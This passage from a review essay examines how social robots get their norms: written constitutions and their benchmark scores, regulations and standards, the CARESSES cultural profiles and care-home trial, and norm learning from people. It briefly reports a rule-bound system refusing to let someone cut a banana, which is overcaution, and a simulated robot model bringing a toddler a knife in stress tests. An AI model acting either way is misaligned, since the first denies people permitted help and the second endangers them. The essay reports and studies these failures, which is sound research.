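| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| The same rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline score of 84.3 per cent is the average of the last row. In normal use, the longest constitution beat having none by only 4.1 points, and the three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent, so most of the good judgement was already in the model. The long constitution made a real difference when the model's values were swapped. However, the figure of 33.6 per cent overstates that difference, because without a constitution the model had to answer a vaguer question. Amending raised the average score of one set of 32 rules from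 68.7 to 80.6 per cent but made Asimov's laws worse.

These constitutions concern safety much more than manners. The benchmark draws partly on reports of injuries treated in American hospitals, which wouldn't include breaches of manners such as an overly familiar "du". One generated constitution tells the robot to "communicate respectfully and politely with humans", but it doesn't define politeness, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

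Google DeepMind's later work has continued to focus on safety. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor benchmark that covers injuries and physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), the Gemini Robotics 2 release of July 2026 added another safety test from the same series. For respectful conversation, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) relies on Gemini's general policies against hate speech, sexually explicit content and the disclosure of personal information. These policies do not specify which greeting a robot should use.

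*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about manners. It gave models control of a simulated household robot. In one set of 100 episodes, a family celebrates the Korean Lunar New Year and the model receives the household's written rules, such as serving elders before children. Six recent commercial models succeeded in 77 to 87 per cent of the episodes, while the much older GPT-4o succeeded in 37 per cent. The study then reversed the rules in 11 episodes, for example by putting children before elders. In 56 of the 57 cases where a model had succeeded under the original rule, it also succeeded under the reversed one. The models were therefore following the written rules rather than customs they already knew. The test covers only one family's customs, with simulated residents.

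Written rules work less well when the robot has trouble recognising that they apply. Jindal and colleagues gave models physical limits, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and asked them to point out which objects in a picture the robot could safely lift. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Those models date from 2025, but newer ones have a related weakness. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models almost always behaved well when they read about everyday situations, yet often failed when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One of the smaller models brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios were meant to provoke failures, so this rate does not predict how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. Still, the gap between reading and acting suggests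 that Sermanet and colleagues' scores, which come from answers to questions, are higher than the same constitutions would achieve on a moving robot.

### Laws and standards

Legislators and standards bodies can also set a robot's norms, and designers then have to work within them. Fiedler's *What's appropriate?!* describes a German restriction on street robots. Under it, a delivery robot on a Berlin pavement would need a special permit to say the "excuse me" that Francis and colleagues recommend. The rule restricts the robot's sound equipment regardless of what the robot says, so it covers a polite phrase as well as misuse of the horn. Fiedler doubts that better regulations would solve the problem. Regulations can set values for speed, lighting and noise, but she thinks much of social behaviour is too subtle for them to specify.

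Engineers are trying to standardise some of the social norms for robots. HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* is a survey by a working group that wants to develop common terms and technical specifications for how humanoid robots use distance, touch, gaze, pointing, gestures, voice and timing. The work is at an early stage, and the group is still asking experts whether they agree with the existing definition of a humanoid robot. A standard could define only how to measure a robot's distance from a person and let each manufacturer choose the distance, or it could set the same distance for every country.

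*Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) is a project of IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards. The project, approved in June 2026, deals with robots in homes, families and schools. It covers risks such as emotional dependency and children confusing a robot with a caregiver, as well as the robot's influence on people's norms. In its *Call for Participation*, IEEE invites people to work on another recommended practice, on "compliance by design" for socially assistive robots, which means building the rules in from the start.

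### Are fixed norms a good idea?

The best argument for fixed norms is that people can read them, test them before the robot is used in public, and hold somebody responsible for them. A passenger who dislikes SEMMI's "du" can complain to Deutsche Bahn, and the company can change the word. Written constitutions have some of the same advantages. When a user of Sermanet and colleagues' system proposed using a knife on a hand, the system generated an objection citing rule 29, which forbids harming living things. But the best-scoring constitution is as long as a short novel, so few railway managers will check all of it before approving a robot.

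Rules also go wrong in unforeseen situations. The same system refused to let someone cut a banana because another rule protected fragile items. One generated rule barred robots from touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a clinic but would be useless in an office. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models on this trade-off: clear rules are predictable and easier to evaluate but can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly, whereas judgement adapts. Sermanet and colleagues also conclude that a constitution must be interpreted with common sense. They are probably right, but this weakens the main argument for fixed norms, because nobody wrote down the model's common sense, so no passenger can read it.

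Many exceptions are unwritten too. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) argues that consent can justify an act that would otherwise break a norm. A robot should not touch strangers, but it may steady a traveller who holds out an arm for help. A designer who adds that exception then has to decide whether a child's outstretched arm counts as consent. Fiedler observes that people notice at once when someone breaks a norm but find it hard to put the norm into words, so a designer won't get a complete list by asking them.

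Customs also change, but a fixed norm stays the same until somebody edits it. DeepMind's amending process doesn't help with this, because it finds situations in which a rule fails, not signs that people have changed their minds. The risk is small for a warning about a wet floor, which will be as welcome in twenty years as it is now. The choice between "du" and "Sie" could look dated much sooner, so a railway that fixes that choice in advance should put someone in charge of reviewing it.

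## Can fixed rules be made to fit different cultures?

Designers can fix a robot's manners in advance for more than one culture. The robot can store several sets of rules and use the set that matches the person's culture. CARESSES, a joint EU-Japanese elderly-care project that began in 2017, tried this. Its engineers worked with specialists in transcultural nursing, which studies how a patient's culture affects their care.

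*The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that starts from what experts know about a person's cultural group and then corrects this as it learns about the individual. In one of the project's scripts, the robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to Britain at 20. It hugs her and asks, "Would you prefer me to call you Kyria Maria?" ("Kyria" is Greek for "Mrs".) She says yes, because that is how people in Cyprus address an older woman. The robot's suggestion comes from general knowledge about Greek culture, and her answer confirms that it suits her.

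The project developed two ways of turning such knowledge into behaviour. One calculates a number, such as a distance, from a country's score on a cultural scale. The other stores probabilities for thousands of possible habits and preferences.

### From a country's score to a talking distance

The scores come from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who rated countries from 0 to 100 on several dimensions of culture. One of these, individualism, is higher where people expect to look after themselves and their immediate families rather than have relatives or other members of their group look after them. Bruno and colleagues used the individualism score to decide how far a robot should stand from someone it is talking to.

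Their method uses fuzzy logic, in which a thing can belong to a category to any degree between 0 and 1. They took the individualism scores of 110 countries and ran a program that looks for clusters. It found two, one of low scores and one of high scores, and these overlap, so a country in the middle belongs partly to both. They then defined two fuzzy categories of distance, "close" and "far", within a range of 0.45 to 1.2 metres, and linked them to the clusters with two rules:

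1. If individualism is low, the distance is close.
2. If individualism is high, the distance is far.

Germany has a score of 67. Suppose this belongs to the low cluster to a degree of 0.1 and to the high cluster to a degree of 0.9, and that "close" centres on 60 centimetres and "far" on 105. (These four numbers are illustrative.) Both rules apply, the second much more strongly, and a weighted average gives the distance:

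0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 105 = 100.5 cm

The actual program cuts off the curve for each distance category at the height given by the rule, merges the two shapes and finds the centre of the combined area. The result is 100.7 centimetres for Germany and 69.9 centimetres for the Arab countries, which share an average score of 38.

Bruno and colleagues say that these results agree with the distances Eresha and colleagues measured, which were about 86 centimetres for Germans and 66 for Arabs. The calculated distance for Arabs is close, but the one for Germans is 15 centimetres too large, and the calculated gap between the groups is about 31 centimetres rather than the measured 20. Both the calculation and the experiment give Germans the larger distance, but this is no evidence for the method, because the two rules guarantee it. Bruno and colleagues also cite the same experiment as a source for the rules,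 so they tested the rules partly on the data that had suggested them.

The clustering is also a problem because it compares the differences between countries' Hofstede scores. Bruno and colleagues classify these scores as ordinal, which means that they rank countries but the differences between them have no meaning.

They then added a rule that men tend to keep a larger distance than women. The robot would stand 64 centimetres from an Arab woman, 85 from a German woman, 88 from an Arab man and 109 from a German man. An Arab man gets more space than a German woman, although the earlier version gave Germans much more space than Arabs. How the robot treats a person can thus depend heavily on which of that person's groups the designer chose to include.

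Hofstede's dimensions are popular with engineers because they are already numerical. Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022), in *Diversity-aware social robots meet people*, argue that these scores are not enough for culturally competent behaviour. They point out that a few indices cannot describe what a wedding is to an Italian, a Greek, an Indian or a Swede. Sgorbissa coordinated CARESSES and co-wrote the fuzzy-logic paper, so he is partly criticising his own work. Lapomarda, Barco and Datteri criticise the same reliance on national values in the wider research on people and robots.

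Designers can also read too much into national scores. In another CARESSES script, Mrs Yamada, a 75-year-old Japanese woman, does not know how to make a video call and asks for a manual. The scriptwriters explain this by calling Japan "one of the most uncertainty avoiding countries on earth". But many 75-year-olds in countries that score low on uncertainty avoidance would also ask for a manual.

Fuzzy rules can work without Hofstede's scores. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a system for social robots that adjusts what the terms in its fuzzy rules mean as the robot interacts with people. For example, what counts as an "adequate" distance can change with experience. In computer simulations, the system learned suitable behaviour for different societies from a fairly small amount of data.

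### A shared vocabulary with different probabilities

CARESSES itself moved beyond distances with a larger system, which Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots*, describe. Its core is an ontology, a structured list of concepts and the relations between them. Green tea is a kind of tea, for example, and tea is something a person may drink at breakfast. The system has three layers:

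- The general layer holds concepts from all the cultures the designers considered. It includes greeting with a wave, a bow or a namaste (palms pressed together), and it includes sleeping on a tatami mat even for a robot in England.
- The cultural layer gives each concept a probability for each culture. Exact statistics are rarely available, so the designers use five levels, from "very low" (0.05) to "very high" (0.7).
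- The personal layer records what the robot has found out about the individual.

When the robot has to greet a British person it knows nothing about, it chooses the most probable greeting, which is a wave. In conversation, it starts with the most probable topic it hasn't yet asked about. If that topic is tea at breakfast, it first asks whether the person eats breakfast, and if the answer is no, it can skip the whole branch of questions. The ontology also includes a question about distance: "Is it ok if I stand this close to you?"

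So far, each answer affects only one habit and those that depend on it. To spread the effect further, Bruno and colleagues added a Bayesian network, a probability model in which evidence about one item changes the estimates for others. Every habit in the network depends on the person's culture. Their example is an Italian woman from Alto Adige, a mainly German-speaking province in northern Italy. The robot might start with a probability of 0.7 that her culture is Italian and 0.3 that it is German.

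Suppose she says that she eats ham for breakfast, and that the system gives this a probability of 0.7 for Germans and 0.05 for Italians. The new probability that her culture is German is

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.21 / 0.245 ≈ 0.86

If the same two values apply to celebrating Pentecost Monday, a public holiday in Germany but not in Italy, what the robot has learned about her breakfast raises its estimate that she celebrates the holiday from 25 to 61 per cent. This lets the robot ask fewer questions if her habits follow national patterns, but it misleads the robot if she eats ham at breakfast only because she likes it.

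Bruno and colleagues tested how many questions this saves, without using a robot. In an online survey, 124 Italians and 35 Germans answered 122 questions about breakfast, sport, holidays and dealings with other people. A program then replayed each person's answers to see how quickly different methods would find everything the person had said yes to. One version of the Bayesian method needed less than half as many questions as asking in random order to find the first half of the yes answers, and about 60 per cent as many to find all of them. The 60 per cent figure covers only the minority of people for whom dropping branches lost no yes answers. It lost some for the others because people are often inconsistent. For example, someone may say that they don't eat breakfast and later that they have coffee at breakfast.

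Random order is easy to beat, because a robot that asked everyone about common habits first would also need fewer questions. Comparing the program with such a robot would show what the cultural knowledge adds. In the test, the program still did clearly better than random order when it started by assuming that an Italian or German was probably Japanese. Starting with the right nationality gave the best results for Italians but made less difference for Germans. Much of the saving therefore seems to come from learning as the answers arrive.

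In *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents*, Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2021) argue that a knowledge base designed by experts suits conversations with older people and children, because it gives designers more control over what the robot says than material collected automatically from the internet would. But somebody has to write a profile for every culture. The care-home trial had three, for English, Indian and Japanese residents.

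A designer without a profile for the user's culture could borrow one from a similar culture, as the script for Mrs Christou does when it applies knowledge about Greece to a Cypriot. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) mentions an experiment in which Dutch participants met one robot customised for German culture and one for Japanese culture. The results tentatively suggested that people accept a robot more readily when its culture is closer to their own, which gives a little support to borrowing profiles.

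### The care-home trial

In 2019 the project tested its robot in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, report that 45 of 99 eligible residents agreed to take part and 33 completed the trial. Fifteen identified primarily as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese, and their average age was 82. The researchers assigned residents at random to one of three groups, balancing the groups by gender:

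- Twelve people received a Pepper robot with the profile for their own culture. It greeted English residents with a wave and brought up topics such as football and the Second World War.
- Eleven received a Pepper with a more limited, generic profile. It guessed at greetings and topics, so it might bow to an English resident and ask about sumo wrestling.
- Ten received their usual care and no robot.

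Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours each over two weeks. In the second week, both versions of the robot adapted to what the resident had told them. Only the tailored version also drew wider conclusions, for instance that someone who liked sumo might like other parts of Japanese culture. Neither these residents nor the care staff knew which version each resident had.

The table gives average scores before and after the trial, except for cultural competence, which residents rated after one week and again after two. Higher scores are better on every measure except loneliness.

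| Measure and range | Tailored robot | Generic robot | No robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Mental health overall (0–100) | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
| Carrying on with usual activities despite emotional problems (0–100) | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
| Physical health overall (0–100) | 57.2 → 53.9 | 59.1 → 55.1 | 61.7 → 62.6 |
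| Loneliness (8–32) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's cultural competence (0–28) | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

The trial's main positive result comes from comparing residents with and without a robot. The change in emotional wellbeing was significantly better with the tailored robot than with no robot (p = 0.019), and also with both robot groups combined (p = 0.031). Neither result would remain significant after correction for the 12 outcomes tested in each comparison. Most of the difference comes from the sharp fall in wellbeing among residents without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see others get one. Changes in loneliness and physical health were not significant.

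The trial found no significant difference between the tailored robot and the generic one, which is the comparison that tests the cultural rules. Comparing either robot with no robot doesn't test them, because both robots talked, played music and made video calls. The result closest to significance was for carrying on with usual activities (p = 0.066). Papadopoulos and colleagues also give p = 0.065 for overall mental health, but their table lists the same figures for the tailored robot against no robot, so one of the two must be a mistake. With 12 people in one group and 11 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.2 standard deviations, so it can't rule out that tailoring helps.

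The ratings of cultural competence most directly measure what the project set out to build. After two weeks, residents rated the tailored robot about one point higher than the generic one on the 28-point scale, a small standardised difference of 0.3. The published averages are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for the generic robot to a four-point advantage for the tailored one. Both robots scored fairly high and improved in the second week. Residents may have liked the way the robots adapted to them, or may just have got used to the robots.

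The trial did not use the distance rules. For safety, the robot stayed where the researchers had put it, within three feet of the resident, who could then say how close it should be. No group had a robot that asked people about their preferences from the start. The generic robot guessed poorly, so even if the tailored robot had clearly done better, the trial would have shown only that good guesses work better than poor ones.

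### Is the group only a first guess?

One objection is that this approach builds stereotypes into a machine, which is one half of the dilemma that Fiedler describes. In their work on CARESSES, Bruno and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with only national knowledge would probably treat people as stereotypes, for example by assuming that all British women have tea at five. They reply that a stereotype treats what is true of most people as true of all, whereas a probability leaves room for exceptions. The robot uses a person's group only as a first guess and drops that guess if the person turns out to be different. Without a first guess, they argue, the robot would need a long and tedious set-up or would start out with few abilities.

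How well this reply works depends on how quickly the robot drops its guess. Suppose that 80 per cent of a group prefer formal address, such as "Sie", and 20 per cent prefer informal address, such as "du". The robot tries "du" once. People who prefer informal address accept it without objecting 90 per cent of the time. The others dislike it, but 20 per cent of the time they let it pass. If a woman from this group doesn't object, the probability that she prefers informal address is

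(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53

A robot that had started with no opinion, at 50 per cent each, would now have reached

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The woman gave both robots the same response, but the first is still almost undecided because of what other people in her group prefer. If a robot has to be 80 per cent sure before it switches to "du" for good, she has to accept "du" twice instead of once. If 95 per cent of her group preferred formal address, she would have to accept it three times. People whose preferences differ from their group's wait longer for the robot to address them correctly.

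One extra acceptance is a small burden, and the designers could fairly argue that the benefit justifies it. If the robot uses the group's usual form, its first words suit 80 people in 100, whereas choosing at random would suit only 50. But the usual form suits none of the 20 who prefer "du", while a random choice would suit half of them.

The calculation also favours the robot by assuming that it tries "du" at all. A robot that acts on its best estimate says "Sie" to everyone in the group. Suppose that people who prefer "du" let "Sie" pass 90 per cent of the time, since it is hardly an insult, and that people who prefer "Sie" never object to it. Each time someone doesn't object, the robot raises its estimate of the probability that this person prefers "Sie". After ten conversations, about a third of those who prefer "du" will still have said nothing, and the robot will put that probability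 at 92 per cent for them.

The robot can solve this by asking first, as it does in the script for Mrs Christou before it calls her "Kyria Maria". However, by then it has already hugged her without asking, and an unwanted hug is much worse than an unwanted title. The designers' reply is strongest when the robot uses group knowledge only to choose what to ask first, because the person can correct a wrong guess in a few seconds by saying no. The reply is weaker when the robot acts on the guess. Even a question can offend if it reveals the guess, as when the robot's first question to a woman of Indian descent is about Bollywood.

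Recchiuto and Sgorbissa want to extend the approach beyond culture to gender, age, disability and sexual orientation, producing what they call a diversity-aware robot. They too describe knowledge about groups as a starting point for learning about individuals. Two of their three imagined cases, though, don't need group knowledge. A robot hands objects to Michele, a wheelchair user, on his right side because his left arm is paralysed. A shop robot asks Andrea, who is non-binary, how to address them. Only the robot that helps Mayra, who has moved from Sri Lanka to Genoa, clearly relies on knowledge about a group, and she values its knowledge of her country.

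### How does the robot know which group someone belongs to?

In the care-home trial, residents said which culture they primarily identified with, and the tailored robot received the matching profile. Telling the robot a person's culture is the most reliable method, and it is practical wherever someone sets the robot up for a particular person. But even a true answer can lead to the wrong profile. Some of the Germans in the online test lived in Italy, and the program generally did better for them when it started from the Italian profile than the German one. Mrs Christou has spent 55 years in Britain, and another woman with the same history might find being called "Kyria Maria" patronising.

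A robot in a station has no such information and would have to guess. Rehm, Bee and colleagues proposed in 2007 that a computer could use a Bayesian network to infer a user's cultural background from their observable behaviour. The CARESSES network can infer it from answers to questions. In more than 85 per cent of the online tests, it identified the nationality the person had declared, but the only options were Italian, German and Japanese, and the tests allowed for a great many questions. A traveller looking for a platform will not stop to answer questions about their daily habits.

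The remaining cues to a person's culture are looks and accent. In one of the scripts that Bruno and colleagues published in 2019, Pepper sees that Mrs Chakrabarti is wearing a sari, infers that she is Indian and greets her with a namaste. She tells it her full name, and it calls her Purnima. This annoys her, because older people in India consider it offensive to be called by their first name, and the robot has to apologise. Pepper is right that she is Indian, but it would draw the same conclusion about a Sri Lankan woman in a sari, or a Berliner wearing one to a friend's wedding.

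When a robot has to guess a person's group, its wrong guesses add to the errors of the group prior. Suppose that 90 per cent of travellers belong to a group in which 80 per cent prefer the formal "Sie", and 10 per cent to a group in which 80 per cent prefer the informal "du". A robot that says "Sie" to everyone is right 74 per cent of the time. A robot that judges the group by accent, and gets it right for 80 per cent of travellers, chooses the preferred form only 68 per cent of the time, because most of the travellers it assigns to the smaller group belong to the larger one. If it took the sizes of the groups into account, it would ignore the accent and say "Sie" to everyone.

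## How can a robot learn norms from the people around it?

A robot can learn norms from people by watching what they do, asking them, letting them correct it, or training on examples they have rated. CARESSES instead relies on cultural profiles from experts. Olson and Forbus add that a robot can learn from stories, such as hearing that a mother was upset with her daughter for doing something. Language models learn from a great deal of text like that, which raises the question of whose stories they learn from.

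Each way of learning relies on an assumption about the people involved, and the robot learns the wrong norm when the assumption is false.

### Watching people

A robot's movement planner needs a penalty for entering someone's personal zone, and the robot could estimate this penalty from how people walk. Suppose travellers in a station walk around a stranger when the detour adds 4 seconds, but pass close by when it would add 9. If they choose the route they dislike least overall, coming close to a stranger is as bad for them as between 4 and 9 seconds of extra walking. The robot can then set its penalty in that range.

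This is the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and learns to choose actions that bring the largest total:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program works out the rewards itself by observing what people do and looking for rewards that would make their behaviour the best choice. *From Learning to Relearning* (Hurtado, Londoño and Valada, 2021) reports that many researchers have used reinforcement learning and its inverse to make robots move among people in a humanlike way, at least under controlled conditions.

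The method assumes that people's behaviour shows what they value, so if the travellers were late for a train, the robot will underestimate the penalty. The method also can't tell a norm from a common preference. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, point out that many people put milk in their coffee but don't demand that others do, whereas people in a coffee shop queue and expect everyone else to. In Bicchieri's terms, a robot that only watches can learn the empirical expectation but has to guess at the normative one.

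One way to guess is to look for behaviour that many different people share. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, treat a norm as a limit on everyone in the same setting, and found that a model built on this idea predicts very well how people infer norms. Suppose a robot starts with a 10 per cent chance that a park has a norm against crossing the lawn. If there is a norm, 90 per cent of people walk round. If there isn't, 30 per cent walk round anyway because they like the path. After one person walks round, the probability of a norm is 25 per cent. After three in a row it is

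(0.1 × 0.9³) / (0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.3³) = 0.0729 / 0.0972 = 0.75

The calculation treats the three people's choices as independent, so three friends walking together would mislead the robot. Wet grass would also mislead it, because everyone would have the same private reason to stay off.

Prohibitions are even harder to learn by watching. As Malle and colleagues note, people who follow their norms seldom break prohibitions, so the robot rarely sees what happens when someone does.

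Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle's *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* describes a program that counts each person it observes as evidence. Someone reading in a library is evidence that people may read there. The program can give some sources more weight than others, so a librarian could count for more than a child running between the shelves. For each norm it calculates an interval [α, β], like those in DIARC's rules. The middle of the interval is the program's estimate of how far people endorse the norm, and more evidence makes the interval narrower.

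The demonstration used survey answers in place of observed behaviour. In the survey, 42 per cent of people said that talking was permitted in a pictured library, and all of them said so for a boardroom. Two simulated agents then moved from the library into the boardroom, taking in these answers one by one. The first agent always knew which room it was in, and its estimate for talking in the library was the interval [0.27, 0.64]. The second was unsure where it was near the doorway, so it counted some boardroom answers towards the library. Its interval was [0.57, 0.78], which excludes the true figure of 0.42. A robot with that interval would probably talk in the library, even though it had not misread anyone's opinion.

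### Asking what is allowed

A robot can ask people about norms instead of interpreting their behaviour, but it still has to recognise where it is. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, combined asking people with recognising places on a Pepper robot at Penn State University in the United States. The experimenters drove Pepper to two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens. At each place, it filmed for 20 seconds while turning its head.

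A neural network turned each image into a list of numbers, and the program grouped similar lists into clusters. If a new view was far from every cluster, Pepper treated it as a new kind of place and asked what it was called. It then deleted the images and kept only the centre and spread of each cluster. When it learned a new kind of place, it used the stored centres and spreads to generate artificial examples of the old kinds, because neural networks otherwise tend to forget what they learned earlier. Pepper was right about four of the five places of a new kind and four of the five places of a kind it already knew.

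Once it had the correct name, Pepper asked up to three yes/no questions, chosen at random, about what it was allowed to do there. Its six possible actions were talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching through its camera, and walking. Ayub and Wagner limited the number of questions to avoid annoying people, and three took about 10 seconds. Pepper learned, for example, that it could talk loudly in a kitchen but in none of the other places, and that it should not use its camera in a bathroom.

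The answers were less consistent than this suggests. Pepper got answers for 24 combinations of place and action, and it recorded contradictory answers for six of them. It could ask at most 30 questions, so it repeated at most six. This means that every time Pepper asked the same question in a second place of the same kind, it got the opposite answer. For example, it was not allowed to talk quietly in the first library but was allowed to in the second.

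"Library" may be too broad a category, since a silent reading room and a lending desk have different rules. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend narrower contexts, such as a patient's room with or without a doctor present. The answers themselves may also have been unreliable. The experimenter typed them all, basing them on earlier studies of norms, without input from anyone who worked in the libraries or kitchens.

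Ayub and Wagner assume that the informant gives correct answers. But a cleaner, a commuter and a tourist may disagree about how loudly a robot in a station should speak, so it is still unclear whom the robot should ask. What a robot learns also depends on how it asks. Pepper asked only what was permitted, so it learned that it could talk loudly or say nothing in a kitchen, but not which it should do. Pepper did not yet act on any of these norms.

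### When informants disagree

Pepper's records and the intervals in the library and boardroom demonstration are based on Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical method for handling uncertain evidence. In ordinary probability, a robot has to divide 100 per cent between "permitted" and "forbidden", but Dempster-Shafer theory lets it leave part of that undecided. The lower end of the interval for "permitted", called belief, is the share of the evidence that supports it. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the share that supports "forbidden". A robot that has heard nothing has the interval [0, 1], while one with equally strong evidence on both sides might have [0.5, 0.5]. Ordinary probability would usually give 0.5 in both cases, even though a robot should respond to them differently.

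The standard way to combine two pieces of evidence is Dempster's rule. Suppose one informant says that a robot must not greet strangers in a waiting room, and the robot gives 0.9 to "forbidden" and leaves 0.1 undecided. A second informant says that it may, and the robot gives 0.9 to "permitted" and again leaves 0.1 undecided. The rule multiplies each part of the first testimony by each part of the second:

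| | Second informant: permitted (0.9) | Second informant: undecided (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **First informant: forbidden (0.9)** | conflict: 0.81 | forbidden: 0.09 |
| **First informant: undecided (0.1)** | permitted: 0.09 | undecided: 0.01 |

The rule discards the 0.81 because a greeting can't be both forbidden and permitted. It then divides the other three numbers by their sum, 0.19, so that they add up to 1. The result is about 0.47 for "forbidden", 0.47 for "permitted" and 0.05 for undecided.

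The robot would have got the same result from a single informant who thought the matter was a toss-up. Here, though, two people are each quite sure and disagree, so the sensible response is to find out whether they belong to different groups or have different situations in mind. The robot could have detected the disagreement from the figure of 0.81, so a designer who uses the rule should at least make the program store it.

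Larger groups make the problem worse. If six informants say "forbidden" and four say "permitted", each with the same weight of 0.9, Dempster's rule assigns 99 per cent of the belief to "forbidden". That would be reasonable if the ten were witnesses to one fact, such as the colour of a car. But in a community split six to four over a greeting, the robot would become almost certain of the majority's view and lose nearly all trace of the minority's.

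*Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024) uses a corrected version of Dempster's rule to combine what people say about norms. Under the original rule, if the robot treats one informant as completely certain, it ignores everyone who disagrees with them. The corrected version always leaves some doubt about each informant, though it still discards the conflict between them. The paper also gives less weight to people who may not mean what they say. In its example, a visitor to an island hears from a friend that nobody has to wear shoes, and then hears a barista, whose boss has just scolded him, shout at a customer to put shoes on. The visitor gives the friend's statement a weight of 0.9 and the barista's 0.3, which combine to give a belief of 0.86 in the friend's view. To set such weights, listeners are supposed to ask how often they would be honest about their own norms in the same position.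 It is hard to see how a robot could do that, as it has no norms of its own.

Ayub and Wagner do not name the rule that Pepper used. It can't have been Dempster's, because a certain "no" followed by a certain "yes" leaves nothing but conflict, and the rule would have to divide by zero. They cite the framework of Sarathy and colleagues, which replaces Dempster's rule with a weighted average:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief from the new evidence

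The two weights add up to 1, and the same formula applies to plausibility. Averaging preserves disagreement better, which is why the first simulated agent's interval stayed close to the 42 per cent who would allow talking. With equal weights, a "no" and a "yes", both fully certain, should give [0.5, 0.5]. Pepper instead recorded [0, 0.5] for talking quietly in a library. Some of its other records are [0.5, 1], presumably from a "yes" followed by a "no". If so, the same two answers can make the robot lean towards silence or towards talking, depending on which library it visited first.

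### Surveys and corrections

In Malle and colleagues' method, researchers first survey a community about its norms, then program the results into a robot as a "starting norm base", and finally let members of the community correct it. Each norm has five parts: the community, the context, the action, how strongly people demand or forbid it (from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest demand), and how many people comply. Because strength is a separate number, a robot can break a weak norm to keep a strong one. The method also treats working efficiently as a norm, with a strength of perhaps 0.3, so the robot would take the time to announce itself before entering a patient's room if the norm for doing so is stronger.

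In the first survey, 80 people recruited online looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. They had a minute per picture to type either what people are supposed to do there or what they are not allowed to do. For each of the eight scenes, the researchers listed the ten most common answers to each question. Of the 80 actions people were supposed to do, 70 appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A robot that moves from one place to another therefore needs a largely new list of things to do, but can keep more of its prohibitions.

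In the second survey, 100 people judged ready-made lists. They recognised more than 90 per cent of the things one is supposed to do in a scene, but also accepted about half of those taken from other scenes. The gap was much smaller for prohibitions, where they recognised roughly 80 per cent of the scene's own and accepted roughly 70 per cent of those from other scenes.

People agree on far more norms than they can list. In two experiments by Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), reported in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, only 32 per cent of people thought of "being quiet" when they listed what is permitted in a library. When other participants saw the seven most common answers, including this one, they accepted them 99 per cent of the time. A robot that asks "What are the rules here?" will therefore learn about far fewer norms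 than one that asks about particular actions.

Malle and colleagues call the correction stage a norm learning game. A person tells the simulated robot, for example, that it is at the front desk and has to take medicine to Ms Jones. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the person can correct three kinds of mistake. The robot may have misjudged the context, it may lack a norm, such as asking the chief physician before collecting pain medication, or it may have the right norms in the wrong order of importance. Because the game takes place in text or virtual reality, the robot can break a prohibition and learn from the reaction without harming anyone.

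The game also makes better use of disagreement than Dempster's rule does. The program can compare the corrections from all its teachers, point out inconsistencies, and ask for clarification. Malle and colleagues suggest that people might then discuss contradictions in their own norms. When the teachers work where the robot will be used, this lets users take part in setting its norms.

The researchers have carried out only the surveys. The game is a proposal, so nobody knows how many corrections a robot would need or whether busy nurses would give them. The surveys also fell short of the method's first step, which is to define the community, because the respondents were online workers. Malle and colleagues say that a hospital would need to ask its own staff and patients, and consult manuals and training materials. The questions were also about what people, rather than robots, should do, so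 a robot that copied the answers would sometimes be wrong. For example, people found one robot less intrusive when it did not join the queue for a lift.

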